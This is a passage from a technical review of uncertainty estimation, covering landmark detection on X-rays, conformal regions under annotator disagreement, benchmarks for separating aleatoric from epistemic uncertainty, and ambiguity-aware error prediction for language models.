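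The split matters much less for gross errors. If the model mistakes one structure for another and puts the point 20 mm away, b² is 400 mm², which is far more than the annotators' spread on any of the five landmarks. Ranking cases by total uncertainty, by the model's own error or by the gain from review would then put this case near the top. A clinic can therefore do without the split more easily if its model's typical failures are around 20 mm than if they are around 2 mm.

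### Quantile binning

The main test on landmarks comes from Schöbs and colleagues, who wanted to catch poor predictions without assuming that the scores are accurate probabilities. Their method, *quantile binning*, learns from held-out images how large the errors are at different levels of the score:

1. Train the landmark model and set aside some images with known marks, about 60 in the case of the cephalograms.
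2. Record the uncertainty score and the error for each of these images.
3. Sort them by score and cut the list into five equal bins. The scores at the cuts become the thresholds.
4. Fit a curve of error against score that may rise or stay level but never fall (isotonic regression). Its values at the thresholds give each bin an estimated range of error.
5. Put each new prediction into a bin according to its score, and send the top bin for review.

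They compared three scores: the peak height in a single network's heatmap, the peak height after averaging five networks' heatmaps, and the scatter of the five networks' peaks.

To test a score, Schöbs and colleagues compared the top bin with the fifth of predictions that had the largest errors. They used the *Jaccard index*, the number of predictions in both groups divided by the number in either. Two random fifths share, on average, a twenty-fifth of all predictions and together cover nine twenty-fifths, so the index expected by chance is about 1/9, or 11%. Over all 19 landmarks, the index was 22% for the averaged peak height and 34% for the scatter of the peaks. If the two groups are equal in size, the top bin contained about 36% and 51% of the worst predictions, respectively, against 20% by chance. The indices were lower for the best predictions, at 18% and 19%, and lowest in the middle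 bins.

Eleven annotators marked five of the landmarks, so the results can be compared with how much the annotators disagreed. The table gives the overlap for the averaged peak height, and the last column is calculated from that overlap.

| Landmark | Annotators' marks | Overlap with the worst fifth | Share of the worst fifth caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, tip of the chin | Spread along one direction | 16% | 28% |
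| L2, on the lower jaw | Spread along one direction | 20% | 33% |
| L3, on a bone edge inside the skull | Wide, closer to round | 23% | 37% |
| L5, a distinct point in a low-contrast area | Moderate, closer to round | 24% | 39% |
| L4, tip of the incisor | Tight | 40% | 57% |

The scatter of the peaks reached 45% on L4 and never fell below 28%. Ambiguity therefore hurts both scores, but peak height does little better than chance on the chin. Annotators' marks spread much less on the chin than on L3, so the amount of disagreement can't be the whole reason.

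Schöbs and colleagues suggest that training on round target blobs makes the averaged heatmap too round to represent a spread along one direction. That is doubtful, because a network's heatmaps can be more elongated than the blobs it trained on. For Thaler and colleagues, the long axis on L2 was 1.98 times the short one in the predicted heatmaps, but only 1.51 times in the target blobs. A simpler explanation is that a smooth edge lowers the peak on nearly every X-ray, so the peak's height is a poor guide to which X-rays the network got wrong. The scatter of the peaks doesn't take the width of the heatmaps into account, so it is less affected. If this is right, the score that works better on ambiguous landmarks also comes closer to measuring the model's own uncertainty, which is evidence for the split, although five landmarks are too few to settle the question.

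Schöbs and colleagues evidently set the bin thresholds separately for each landmark, since pooling 19 landmarks across 60 images would have given over 1,100 samples instead of 60. Separate thresholds remove much of the confounding between landmarks, so the earlier score that rated every L2 prediction as uncertain and every L4 prediction as certain would get no credit here. Some confounding remains, because the same landmark is more ambiguous on some X-rays than on others.

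Because each landmark has its own threshold, the method also adjusts for the landmark's difficulty. With a single threshold for all landmarks, as in Chow's rule, most flagged predictions would come from the ambiguous landmarks. Quantile binning instead flags about a fifth of the predictions for every landmark, including the incisor. This is closer to what review requires, but it still sends a reviewer as many predictions for L2 as for L4.

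Each error is the distance to one radiologist's mark, which limits how well any score can do. If a model were perfect on L2 and the radiologist's marks scattered equally on every X-ray, which X-rays fell in the worst fifth would be random, and no score could beat 11% on average. Part of the gap between L4 and the other landmarks may come from this limit.

Schöbs and colleagues also varied the number of bins and concluded that the top bin is more accurate when there are fewer bins. For the scatter of the peaks, the overlap was 50% with two bins and 25% with ten, but chance would give 33% and 5%. With ten bins, a clinic that reviews a tenth of the predictions catches about 40% of the worst tenth, four times as many as random choice would. With two bins, it reviews half and catches 67% of the worst half, only a third more than random choice would. The score is therefore most useful for finding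 extreme failures, and the split matters least for those.

Results on heart scans fit this pattern. On four-chamber views, where one network had a mean error of 10 mm with a standard deviation of 19 mm, the scatter of the peaks was clearly best at finding the worst fifth. On the easier short-axis views, no score was clearly better. Schöbs and colleagues recommend averaged peak height as the default because it comes with more accurate predictions, but they recommend the scatter of the peaks for landmarks known to be ambiguous in one direction. So even choosing between the scores requires some knowledge of how annotators disagree.

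### Hard for one model or hard for all

In a thesis, Schobs, the first author of that study, tried to find out which kind of uncertainty had led to the flags. Schobs took the images that one model rated as certain and checked whether other models also did better on them. All the models should improve if the flagged images were difficult in themselves, but the others should gain nothing if the flags reflected only the first model's ignorance.

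On the four-chamber heart scans, the model rated 42% of the images as certain, and its mean error was 4.40 mm on these, compared with 9.51 mm on all images. Other networks also had lower errors on the same selection. The mean error of a U-Net, a common type of network for medical images, fell from 7.78 to 5.72 mm, and that of another network fell from 13.33 to 8.40 mm. Many of the images flagged as uncertain were of poor quality, with scanning artefacts.

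This shows that the flags are useful beyond the model that produced them. It is weaker evidence that the uncertainty was aleatoric, because the models all learned from the same kind of scans. A heart with a shape that is rare in the training data would be difficult for all of them, and training on more such hearts would help. The first model also improved more than the U-Net, by 54% against 26%, which suggests that part of the score was specific to the first model. The flags caught errors but did not show whether the remedy was a new scan, more training data or a different network.

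### Conformal regions

*Conformal prediction* gives a region that should contain the landmark with a chosen probability, instead of ranking the predictions. In the simplest version, a researcher measures the model's error on 99 held-out X-rays and uses the 95th smallest error as the radius of a circle around each new prediction. If a new X-ray comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so there is a 95% chance that it is among the smallest 95 and the landmark is inside the circle.

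The argument needs no assumption about the network or the shape of the errors, but it guarantees coverage only on average over X-rays, not for each one. If the region contained the mark on every image outside the hardest fifth but on only 75% of the images within it, overall coverage would still be 95%. Jonkers and colleagues note that a useful guarantee for each image is impossible without further assumptions. One can calibrate separately for chosen groups, such as landmarks or clinics, but each group then has fewer images.

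The region's size can also depend on the model's uncertainty score for each image, as with the spheres Arrabi and colleagues used to position an X-ray machine. Jonkers and colleagues adapt the region to the heatmap by finding a brightness threshold that 95% of the calibration marks exceed and including every point above it. On the chin, the region can be a streak along the bone, whereas a rectangle aligned with the image would include a lot of empty space.

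They tested 95% regions on the cephalograms. The last column is the rank correlation between a region's area and the prediction's error.

| Method | Marks inside the region | Median area (mm²) | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5.5% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Ensemble | 25.2% | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Ellipse from the heatmap | 78.6% | 4.27 | 0.40 |
| Conformal, rectangle | 95.5% | 14.62 | 0.37 |
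| Conformal, heatmap threshold | 94.6% | 9.00 | 0.34 |

Jonkers and colleagues correctly conclude that dropout and ensembles drastically underestimate total uncertainty. But this isn't a fair test of the two methods as epistemic scores, because the spread of the networks' predictions isn't supposed to include disagreement among annotators.

The last column matters more for error detection. The ensemble's regions miss three quarters of the marks, but their size tracks the error slightly better than the size of any conformal region does. Conformal prediction corrects the scale of a score but can't fix a poor ranking. Multiplying every radius by the same constant can raise coverage from 25% to 95% without changing the order of the predictions or the AUROC.

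An orthodontist who wants to know whether an angle could be on the other side of a cut-off still needs a region of the right size, and for that purpose the cause of the uncertainty may not matter. Jonkers and colleagues also tried sharpening or flattening all the heatmaps by one fitted constant, without a conformal guarantee. Averaged over an ensemble, this gave 94.3% coverage on the cephalograms but only 87.5% on CT scans of the lower jaw, where the conformal heatmap regions reached 93.2%.

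### Whose mark the region contains

The guarantee applies to marks made in the same way as those used for calibration. Jonkers and colleagues used only the junior radiologist's marks, so their regions should contain that person's mark 95% of the time. This choice was reasonable because the marks in different parts of the collection are shifted relative to each other. But the guarantee doesn't extend to marks made by the senior radiologist or by orthodontists in general.

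The published areas suggest a large difference. If the eleven annotators' marks are Gaussian, an ellipse containing 95% of them needs an area of about 51 mm² on L2 and 44 mm² on L3. The conformal heatmap regions have a mean area of 12.1 mm² and a standard deviation of 8.0 mm². Given those two figures, the regions for these two of the 19 landmarks can average at most about 35 mm², and are probably much smaller, so they must leave out more than 5% of the marks that annotators as a group would make.

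A majority vote causes the same problem in classification. If 60% of annotators label each image A and the model always outputs the set {A}, the set always contains the voted answer but contains a random annotator's answer only 60% of the time. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, found this problem with photographs of skin conditions, on which dermatologists often disagree. When they calibrated the sets to contain the voted diagnosis 72% of the time, coverage of the dermatologists' own answers fell 10% short on average.

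Their remedy is to calibrate on labels drawn at random from the experts' answers. With one draw per image, the ordinary guarantee applies, but the result depends on which labels are drawn. Several draws per image make the result more stable, but the repeated copies break the assumption that all the calibration cases are interchangeable with the new one. The simpler version of the method then guarantees only 90% coverage when the target is 95%, although coverage stays close to 95% in practice. A second version sets aside some calibration images to correct for the repeated draws and can guarantee just under 95%.

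Later work reaches the full guarantee in two other ways. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) keeps a label if any of the draws would have kept it. The guarantee holds because each draw is sufficient to provide it, but adding draws can only enlarge the sets. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) replaces the usual p-values with e-values, measures of evidence against a label that average at most 1 when the label is correct. Averaging e-values preserves that property, so the guarantee still holds when all the draws are used.

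All these remedies need several labels for each calibration image. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) uses repeated draws for images with several labels and a single label for the rest, and recommends that researchers collect more labels. One label per image is enough for the guarantee if each comes from a randomly chosen annotator, but not if the labels always come from the same person or from a vote.

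Whether a model's confidence is too high or too low can depend on which label it is compared with. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses a label drawn at random from the annotators' labels instead of the majority label. If a model is 90% confident in A on images where 60% of annotators chose A, it looks too cautious against the majority label, which is always A, but it is far too confident against a randomly drawn label, which is A only 60% of the time.

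### Large regions with different causes

Even a region calibrated to the whole pool of annotators doesn't show why it is large. Suppose the predicted variance along the bone is 6.25 mm² on each of two chins, so both have the same correct 95% interval, extending 4.9 mm either way. On the first chin, 4 mm² of the variance is the model's expected squared error and 2.25 mm² is annotators' scatter. Replacing the prediction with one reviewer's mark lowers the expected squared error against another annotator's mark from 6.25 to 4.5 mm². On the second, the model's error accounts for 0.25 mm² and the annotators' scatter for 6 mm², so the same replacement raises the expected squared error from 6.25 to 12 mm².

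It can help to compare the region with the known spread of annotators' marks for that landmark. On the tip of the incisor, an ellipse containing 95% of the marks covers about 5 mm², so a region of 50 mm² there suggests that the model is unsure and a reviewer should look. On L2, annotators' disagreement alone would produce a region of that size. But the comparison requires several people to have marked the same X-rays, and the average spread for a landmark may not fit a particular X-ray.

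## Whether present methods keep the two kinds apart

The ensemble formulas split the uncertainty of every prediction into an aleatoric and an epistemic score, and several groups have tested whether the scores measure these two kinds of uncertainty. In a fair test, the aleatoric score should rise where annotators disagree and be unaffected by a shortage of training data, while the epistemic score should rise where data are short and be unaffected by disagreement.

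In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) use *consistency* to mean that the aleatoric and epistemic scores each respond to their own kind of uncertainty, and *orthogonality* to mean that neither responds to the other kind. Consistency alone is weak evidence that a method separates the two, because total uncertainty rises with either kind. A model that reported total uncertainty as both scores would still be consistent.

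### Changing one kind at a time

Nobody can observe the true amounts of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a collection of photographs, so de Jong and colleagues change one at a time and watch both scores. In one experiment they retrain the same network on between 1% and 100% of the training images, which should change only the epistemic score. In the other they swap between 0% and 100% of the training labels at random, which should change only the aleatoric score. The loss of accuracy stands in for the uncertainty that each experiment adds. If r(A, noise) is the correlation between the aleatoric score and the loss of accuracy in the label-noise experiment, and the other three correlations follow the same pattern, the overall error is

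¼ × ( |r(A, noise) − 1| + |r(E, data) − 1| + |r(A, data)| + |r(E, noise)| ).

Perfect separation gives 0. Reporting total uncertainty twice gives 0.5.

They tested the entropy formula and a version of Kendall and Gal's learned variance, each with four ways of producing several predictions, on two image datasets, one dataset of wine measurements and one of brain signals. The average error was 0.36 to 0.46 for the entropy formula and 0.51 to 0.73 for the learned variance, which therefore did no better than reporting total uncertainty twice. With the entropy formula, most of the error came from the last two terms, meaning that the scores changed in response to things that should not have affected them.

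On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric score rose as the training set grew, possibly because the networks had memorised the smaller sets. De Jong and colleagues trained for longer on those sets, so with 1% of the data the network saw each image a hundred times as often, and a network that has memorised its labels gives a low aleatoric score. When they instead fine-tuned an ensemble from a network already trained on other photographs, the aleatoric score fell as the data grew. Both unwanted correlations were above 0.9, and the overall error was 0.545, against 0.332 for training from scratch. All three members of the fine-tuned ensemble started from the same weights, which limited how much they could differ.

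De Jong and colleagues got their best result from an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The ensemble's epistemic score passed both parts of the test, and its correlation with the effect of label noise was only 0.015. The aleatoric score failed one part, and its correlation with the effect of data size was 0.947. Each correlation was computed from four settings and a single run. The researchers checked on CIFAR-10 that four settings give nearly the same overall error as ten, but a correlation near zero can also come from a score that rises and then falls. Correlation also ignores the size of a change, so an aleatoric score that rose in a straight line from 0.500 to 0.505 bits would get the worst possible mark for leakage.

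The label-noise experiment needs changing before anyone applies it to landmarks. The epistemic variance of the average of n marks is σ²/n, so it quadruples when the annotators' scatter doubles. In the earlier example of 25 marks on a chin, it would rise from 0.09 to 0.36 mm², and a correct score should rise too. Mutual information largely avoids this problem. With two possible answers and n labels, it is about 0.72/n bits however the annotators split, unless they are nearly unanimous.

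Random swaps also imitate real disagreement poorly, because they affect every image equally, while real annotators agree on most photographs and confuse a cat with a dog on a few. Passing the test shows that the scores behave well on average over a whole collection, but as de Jong and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that they are right for individual images.

### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

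An earlier benchmark on individual images, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), compared nineteen methods on thirteen tasks. Twelve of the methods produce a pair of scores from the entropy formula. The rank correlation between the two scores was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods on ImageNet and at least 0.88 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

Each kind of score also detected what the other was meant to measure. The epistemic scores tracked disagreement among human annotators notably well, while the aleatoric scores were almost always better than the epistemic ones at identifying photographs that the researchers had blurred or otherwise corrupted. The ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights, which may have increased the correlation between the two kinds of score. But de Jong and colleagues say that the CIFAR-10 networks were not pretrained,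 and the correlations there were even higher.

Part of the correlation comes from the formula for mutual information, the epistemic score. A classifier computes a raw output for each class, then converts these outputs into probabilities. Suppose two networks' raw outputs differ by the same amount on two images. On the first image, where the average prediction is 50/50, the networks might give one class probabilities of 62% and 38%, for a mutual information of 0.043 bits. On the second, where the average is about 95/5, the same difference gives 92% and 97%, and only 0.008 bits. The epistemic score is therefore about five times as high on the first image, although the raw outputs differ equally on both.

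Mucsányi and colleagues found one pair of scores with a rank correlation of only 0.15. The aleatoric score was the entropy of an ordinary network. The epistemic score came from the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. This score was the best at detecting corrupted photographs and was unrelated to human disagreement. However, the method's training included photographs corrupted at the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. It may have learned to recognise corruption of that severity more than to measure the network's epistemic uncertainty.

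### Nineteen combinations on medical scans

Results are more encouraging for image segmentation. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) combined four ways of modelling aleatoric uncertainty with five treatments of epistemic uncertainty. The simplest aleatoric model, a *softmax* network, outputs one set of class probabilities for each pixel. The other three (a stochastic segmentation network, a probabilistic U-Net and a diffusion model) can draw many different outlines of the same object. The epistemic treatments were an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout, two versions of SWAG (which samples weights from a Gaussian fitted to the last part of one training run), and no treatment. The softmax network with no epistemic treatment was excluded because its output for a given image never varies, which left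 19 of the 20 combinations.

They trained all 19 from scratch on each of three collections, five times over. Four radiologists had outlined nodules on 15,096 slices of lung CT scans, four had outlined throat tumours on 2,260 slices of MRI scans, and five ophthalmologists had outlined two parts of the optic nerve on 1,345 photographs of the retina. There were three tasks, each with a score that theory says should do best:

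- The epistemic score should be best at detecting unfamiliar images, which were artificially degraded scans or retinal photographs from other cameras.
- The aleatoric score should be best at showing where annotators disagree, pixel by pixel.
- Total uncertainty should be best for calibration, that is, for predicting how often the model is right.

For each task, Christensen and colleagues divide the result of the theoretically right score by that of a wrong one and convert the ratio to a scale from −1 to 1:

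Δ = (arctan(right / wrong) − 45°) / 45°.

For calibration error, where lower is better, Christensen and colleagues reverse the sign. Zero means the two scores did equally well. The scale is hard to interpret when the task is detecting unfamiliar images, because a useless score still has an AUROC of 0.5, so even a perfect epistemic score paired with a useless aleatoric one would get only 0.41. They warn against reading much into the absolute values and mainly compare combinations on the same task.

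The right score performed better for most combinations and tasks. The next table gives average ranks over the three tasks, from 1 (best) to 19, for all the ensembles and for the softmax network with dropout. "Separation" is the rank by Δ.

| Combination | Performance: lung, throat, retina | Separation: lung, throat, retina |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ensemble | 4.8, 1.6, 2.5 | 6.4, 4.8, 5.0 |
| Stochastic segmentation network, ensemble | 7.9, 2.8, 5.5 | 10.3, 5.1, 5.6 |
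| Probabilistic U-Net, ensemble | 8.4, 12.6, 6.9 | 9.1, 6.7, 6.2 |
| Diffusion, ensemble | 3.7, 7.8, 9.8 | 6.5, 7.7, 7.5 |
| Softmax, dropout | 10.5, 4.3, 5.4 | 9.9, 8.4, 10.2 |

The plain softmax ensemble had the best separation rank on all three collections and the best performance on two. On the lung scans, only the diffusion ensemble performed better. However, the ambiguity task favours simple networks. It compares the aleatoric score with the variance of the annotators' outlines at each pixel. That variance depends only on the share of annotators who included the pixel, which a softmax network can output directly. The task does not reward the other models for drawing coherent outlines.

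The separation was still incomplete. The choice of aleatoric model should not affect the detection of unfamiliar images, but it did in the combinations without an ensemble, especially on the lung scans.

Christensen and colleagues suspect *epistemic collapse*, in which different networks make nearly the same prediction, so the epistemic score almost vanishes. Earlier work found that this gets worse as networks grow. In Christensen and colleagues' results, the epistemic score averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric one for every combination that had an epistemic treatment, so total uncertainty was nearly the same as aleatoric. Ensembles collapsed less than dropout.

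Collapse could explain why total uncertainty added little to calibration, but it is less convincing as a general cause. An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so tiny epistemic scores can detect unfamiliar images as well as large ones. Softmax networks also collapsed more than the other three types, yet the softmax ensemble separated the two kinds best. Christensen and colleagues did not test the idea directly by varying the size of their networks. They did try multiplying the epistemic score by a constant, without success. *JUCAL* instead stretches the differences between the networks' raw outputs by a fitted factor, with a second factor for the aleatoric part. This improved log loss on text classification by up to 15%, but the factors are fitted to improve predictions, and better predictions can still split the uncertainty incorrectly.

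### Ambiguous faces and unfamiliar pictures

The clearest example of both scores following human disagreement comes from photographs of faces. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) trained five networks to recognise emotions on FER+, a collection of faces each judged by up to ten people. On 3,563 test faces, the annotators' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.657 with the aleatoric score and 0.586 with the epistemic score. The difference is too large to be chance, but it is small for two scores that are supposed to measure different things.

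The two scores performed even more similarly on unfamiliar pictures. Inoshita and Ueno corrupted the test faces with noise, blur and similar damage, and both scores rose. The epistemic score separated damaged from clean faces with an average AUROC of 0.599, and the aleatoric score with 0.587. The epistemic score's AUROC rose to 0.699 at the highest level of damage and was 0.754 on 176 pictures with no face.

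Inoshita and Ueno then built a rule from the scores. Their system rejects a picture if its epistemic score is high. If only the aleatoric score is high, it keeps the picture and reports the emotion as ambiguous. They tested this on a mixture of clean and damaged faces, with the threshold set to reject 70% of the damaged ones. The system kept 18.0% of the ambiguous clean faces when it rejected by epistemic score, compared with 9.8% when it rejected by the confidence of a single network.

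That is nearly twice as many, but rejecting pictures at random would have kept 30%. Both scores rejected ambiguous faces more readily than damaged ones, which is the mistake the system was meant to avoid. Inoshita and Ueno argue that no single score could do this job, but their rejection step uses only the epistemic score, so the comparison is between two single scores. A small classifier that took both scores and several related measures did better on kinds of damage it hadn't seen. On a curve of ambiguous faces kept against damaged faces rejected, the area was 0.476 for the classifier, 0.431 for the epistemic score and 0.377 for single-network confidence, all below the 0.5 expected from random rejection. The two scores together do contain information that a single confidence score lacks, but not yet enough to be useful on damaged faces.

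Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, found the same overlap with eight smaller networks. On CIFAR-10H, human disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.363 with the networks' average entropy and 0.315 with the spread of their votes. All eight networks gave the same answer on 93% of the images on which people agreed, but also on 78% of those on which people differed. The 78% overstates the problem, because a single dissenting vote among about 51 counts as a difference. The networks were also trained on one label per image, so their training data did not show which images were ambiguous.

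Evidence from text is more limited. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) classify the emotions in Reddit comments. They keep a language model fixed and draw 30 versions of its last layer that are plausible given the training data. For each emotion, they compare the average aleatoric score with how often annotators disagreed about it. The rank correlation was 0.489 when they trained on the annotators' vote shares and 0.556 when they trained on majority labels. On the test set, these fell to 0.336 and 0.417. Because there are only 23 emotions, the 95% interval for the 0.489 correlation is wide, from 0.10 to 0.78. A correlation across emotions also doesn't show that the score can find the ambiguous comments within one emotion.

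They do not report a correlation between the epistemic score and disagreement, so half of the test is missing. Two other results suggest that their epistemic score was poor. When they used it to choose which comments to label next, the final accuracy was 8% to 30% in three runs, against about 45% for choosing at random, which they attribute to the selection concentrating on rare emotions. In their work on faces, Inoshita and Ueno tried the same sampling method on the last layer of a fixed network and dropped it because the epistemic score did not change when the pictures were damaged.

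The aleatoric estimate is easier to improve when disagreement labels are available. On restaurant reviews, Mukherjee and colleagues trained an output on annotators' answers, and it reached a correlation more than twice the 0.345 of an ordinary ensemble.

### When a correlation is no failure

De Jong and colleagues object to judging methods by the correlation between their aleatoric and epistemic scores. If ambiguous images are also rare in the training data, both kinds of uncertainty are high on the same images, so even perfect scores would correlate. For a dataset as varied as ImageNet, De Jong and colleagues consider a high correlation a sign of a good model.

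The argument is right in principle, but it can excuse only so much. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, then

correlation of the scores = r_A × r_E × r_true,

where r_A and r_E are the correlations of each score with the quantity it should measure, and r_true is the correlation between the two true quantities. For the scores to correlate at 0.78, the true quantities must correlate at 0.78 or more, even if both scores are perfect. If each score correlates with its true quantity at less than 0.88, no true correlation is high enough. The rest must come from errors that the two scores share, and shared errors are a failure of separation.

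Mucsányi and colleagues anticipated the objection and agree that ImageNet has fewer training images of the ambiguous kinds. They estimated the unavoidable correlation by comparing the models' epistemic scores with the entropy of human labels, and found that it was at most 0.45, well short of 0.78. The true value could be higher, because human labels are a noisy measure of ambiguity. Even the best scores of any type in their benchmark correlated with the labels at only 0.46. If label noise limited a perfect measure of ambiguity to a correlation of 0.6, for instance, an observed 0.45 would correspond to a true 0.75. The true value could also be lower, because an epistemic score that picks up ambiguity by mistake would raise the estimate.

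Disagreement between people may not be purely aleatoric. De Jong and colleagues left FER+ out of their test because people may disagree about a face when its emotion is ambiguous, but also when the features that identify the emotion are hard, though not impossible, to find. A network would need more examples to learn faces of the second kind, so its epistemic score for them should be high. On this reading, some of the 0.586 that Inoshita and Ueno found reflects correct behaviour.

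Separating these explanations requires changing the amount of data and the amount of disagreement independently for the same image. With landmarks, a researcher could group a large collection of X-rays by jaw shape, randomly choose about half the shapes, and train an ensemble without nine tenths of the X-rays with those shapes. The researcher would then train a second ensemble, leaving out nine tenths of the X-rays with the other shapes instead. Every test X-ray would have scores from an ensemble trained on many similar jaws and from one trained on few, while the image, its difficulty and its annotators stayed the same. To change the disagreement, the researcher would repeat the training with marks from one annotator instead of marks drawn from a panel.

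| Change in training | Aleatoric score should | Epistemic score should |
|---|---|---|
| More X-rays of the same jaw shape | Stay the same | Fall |
| Marks from a panel instead of one annotator | Rise | Rise only as far as σ²/n requires |

If ambiguous jaws had high epistemic scores because they were rare, their scores should fall to those of clear jaws once there are many examples of both, after allowing for σ²/n. If they were hard to learn, their scores should fall more slowly, and the model's distance from the panel's average should fall too. If the scores stayed high after that distance had become small, they would reflect the annotators' disagreement.

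## Whether knowing the ambiguity improves error detection

Even an imperfect estimate of ambiguity might improve error detection. The usual uncertainty scores work much better on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, so a detector that could recognize ambiguous questions could give the scores less weight on them. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested this on language models in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*.

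They used three sets of questions. In AmbigQA (2,002 test questions), human annotators had marked the ambiguous questions, such as what the most common rock in the Earth's crust is (granite on the continents, but mafic rock under the oceans). TriviaQA (7,993 questions) officially has one answer per question, so a language model labelled the underspecified ones. NCQA has 100 yes-or-no test questions on which the evidence may conflict, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages.

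The five models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B, a "Spectrum" version of each with extra training to give varied answers, and A²Search-7B, which was trained to recognise ambiguous questions. Each model gave one main answer and ten sampled ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched any reference answer.

Four of the six uncertainty scores also appeared in Tomov and colleagues' test: semantic entropy, maximum sentence probability, SAR and iterative prompting. The fifth, semantic energy, uses the model's outputs before they are converted to probabilities, which helps when all the samples give the same wrong answer and the entropy is zero. The sixth, CoCoA, combines the model's confidence in its main answer with how much that answer differs in meaning from the samples.

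### Two error predictors or one penalty

The baseline is a small neural network that converts one or more scores into a predicted chance of error. The first ambiguity-aware design trains two such networks, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones. If a is the probability that a question is ambiguous, the combined prediction is

(1 − a) × clear-question prediction + a × ambiguous-question prediction.

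The second design keeps a single network and adds a penalty for ambiguity, whose size depends on a constant λ:

rejection score = predicted error + λa.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried each design with the true label a, which is 0 or 1, and with a value of a predicted by another network.

An invented example shows how the label can help. Suppose there are four equally large groups of answers with these error rates:

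| | Low entropy | High entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear questions | 20% | 80% |
| Ambiguous questions | 45% | 60% |

Entropy alone separates only the left column from the right, which gives an AUROC of 0.69. Two networks can put all four groups in the correct order, which raises the AUROC to 0.74. A penalty can do no better here than entropy alone, at 0.69, because ambiguity should raise the predicted error at low entropy and lower it at high entropy, while λ moves both in the same direction.

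### Pac-Man and the sonnet

Staliūnaitė and colleagues illustrate the penalty design with two questions. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two valid answers (256 in total, or 21 before the difficulty levels off), while "How many lines are there in a sonnet?" has only one (14). The baseline, which used only semantic entropy, predicted a 73.8% chance of error on the Pac-Man question. Adding predicted ambiguity lowered this to 0.0% and gave a prediction of 1.2% for the sonnet question.

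Ambiguity can't explain much of that fall, because the predicted ambiguity was only slightly higher for Pac-Man (0.527) than for the sonnet (0.440). The formula works on log-odds, and a fall from 73.8% to below 0.05% lowers them by at least 8.6. If the ambiguity term had caused all of this, it would also have lowered the sonnet's log-odds by at least 7.2, giving a clear question 83% of the adjustment meant for an ambiguous one.

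On average, ambiguity is not a reason to trust an answer, although the example suggests it is. On AmbigQA, Qwen3-14B answered 31.5% of the ambiguous questions correctly and 34.6% of the clear ones, even though an ambiguous question has more acceptable answers.

### How much the labels add

The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) for Qwen3-14B, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, using the design with two networks.

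| Score | AmbigQA: no label | Predicted label | True label | TriviaQA: no label | Predicted label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| Semantic energy | 0.392 | 0.520 | 0.460 | 0.754 | 0.778 | 0.757 |
| Max. sentence probability | 0.483 | 0.512 | 0.504 | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.738 |
| SAR | 0.525 | 0.539 | 0.543 | 0.735 | 0.773 | 0.739 |
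| CoCoA | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.753 | 0.773 | 0.752 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| All six together | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Predicted ambiguity labels improve error detection with semantic entropy by about 0.09 on AmbigQA and 0.12 on TriviaQA. Adding the other five scores without any ambiguity label improves it more, from 0.421 to 0.555 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.787 on TriviaQA. With all six scores, predicted labels add only 0.016 on AmbigQA. On TriviaQA they add 0.008, or 0.026 with the penalty design, which reached 0.813.

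The other four models show the same thing. These figures are again for two networks, with all six scores.

| Model | AmbigQA: no label | Predicted label | True label | TriviaQA: no label | Predicted label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.632 | 0.633 | 0.651 | 0.848 | 0.849 | 0.848 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |
| Spectrum-Llama | 0.461 | 0.462 | 0.483 | 0.831 | 0.832 | 0.831 |
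| Spectrum-Qwen | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0.565 | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| A²Search-7B | 0.543 | 0.580 | 0.573 | 0.742 | 0.755 | 0.746 |

The AmbigQA column for true labels is the best evidence that ambiguity itself matters. Adding these human-made labels to an error predictor that already has every score raises the ratio for all five models, but only by 0.019 on average. The penalty design with true labels did worse than no label for four of the five models on AmbigQA and for all five on TriviaQA, as one would expect if ambiguity has opposite effects at low and high entropy.

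On TriviaQA, using the true ambiguity labels makes almost no difference to error detection, but the labels may be poor. Staliūnaitė and colleagues say that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, but the accuracies they report for all, clear and ambiguous questions imply that the language model labelled about 48% as ambiguous.

### What the ambiguity predictor detects

The network that predicts ambiguity isn't very good at it. Its AUROC is 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA, about 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.61 to 0.65 on NCQA. Yet its predictions often improve error detection more than the true labels do. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label, which makes sense if ambiguity comes in degrees. The network may also have learned signs of error unrelated to ambiguity.

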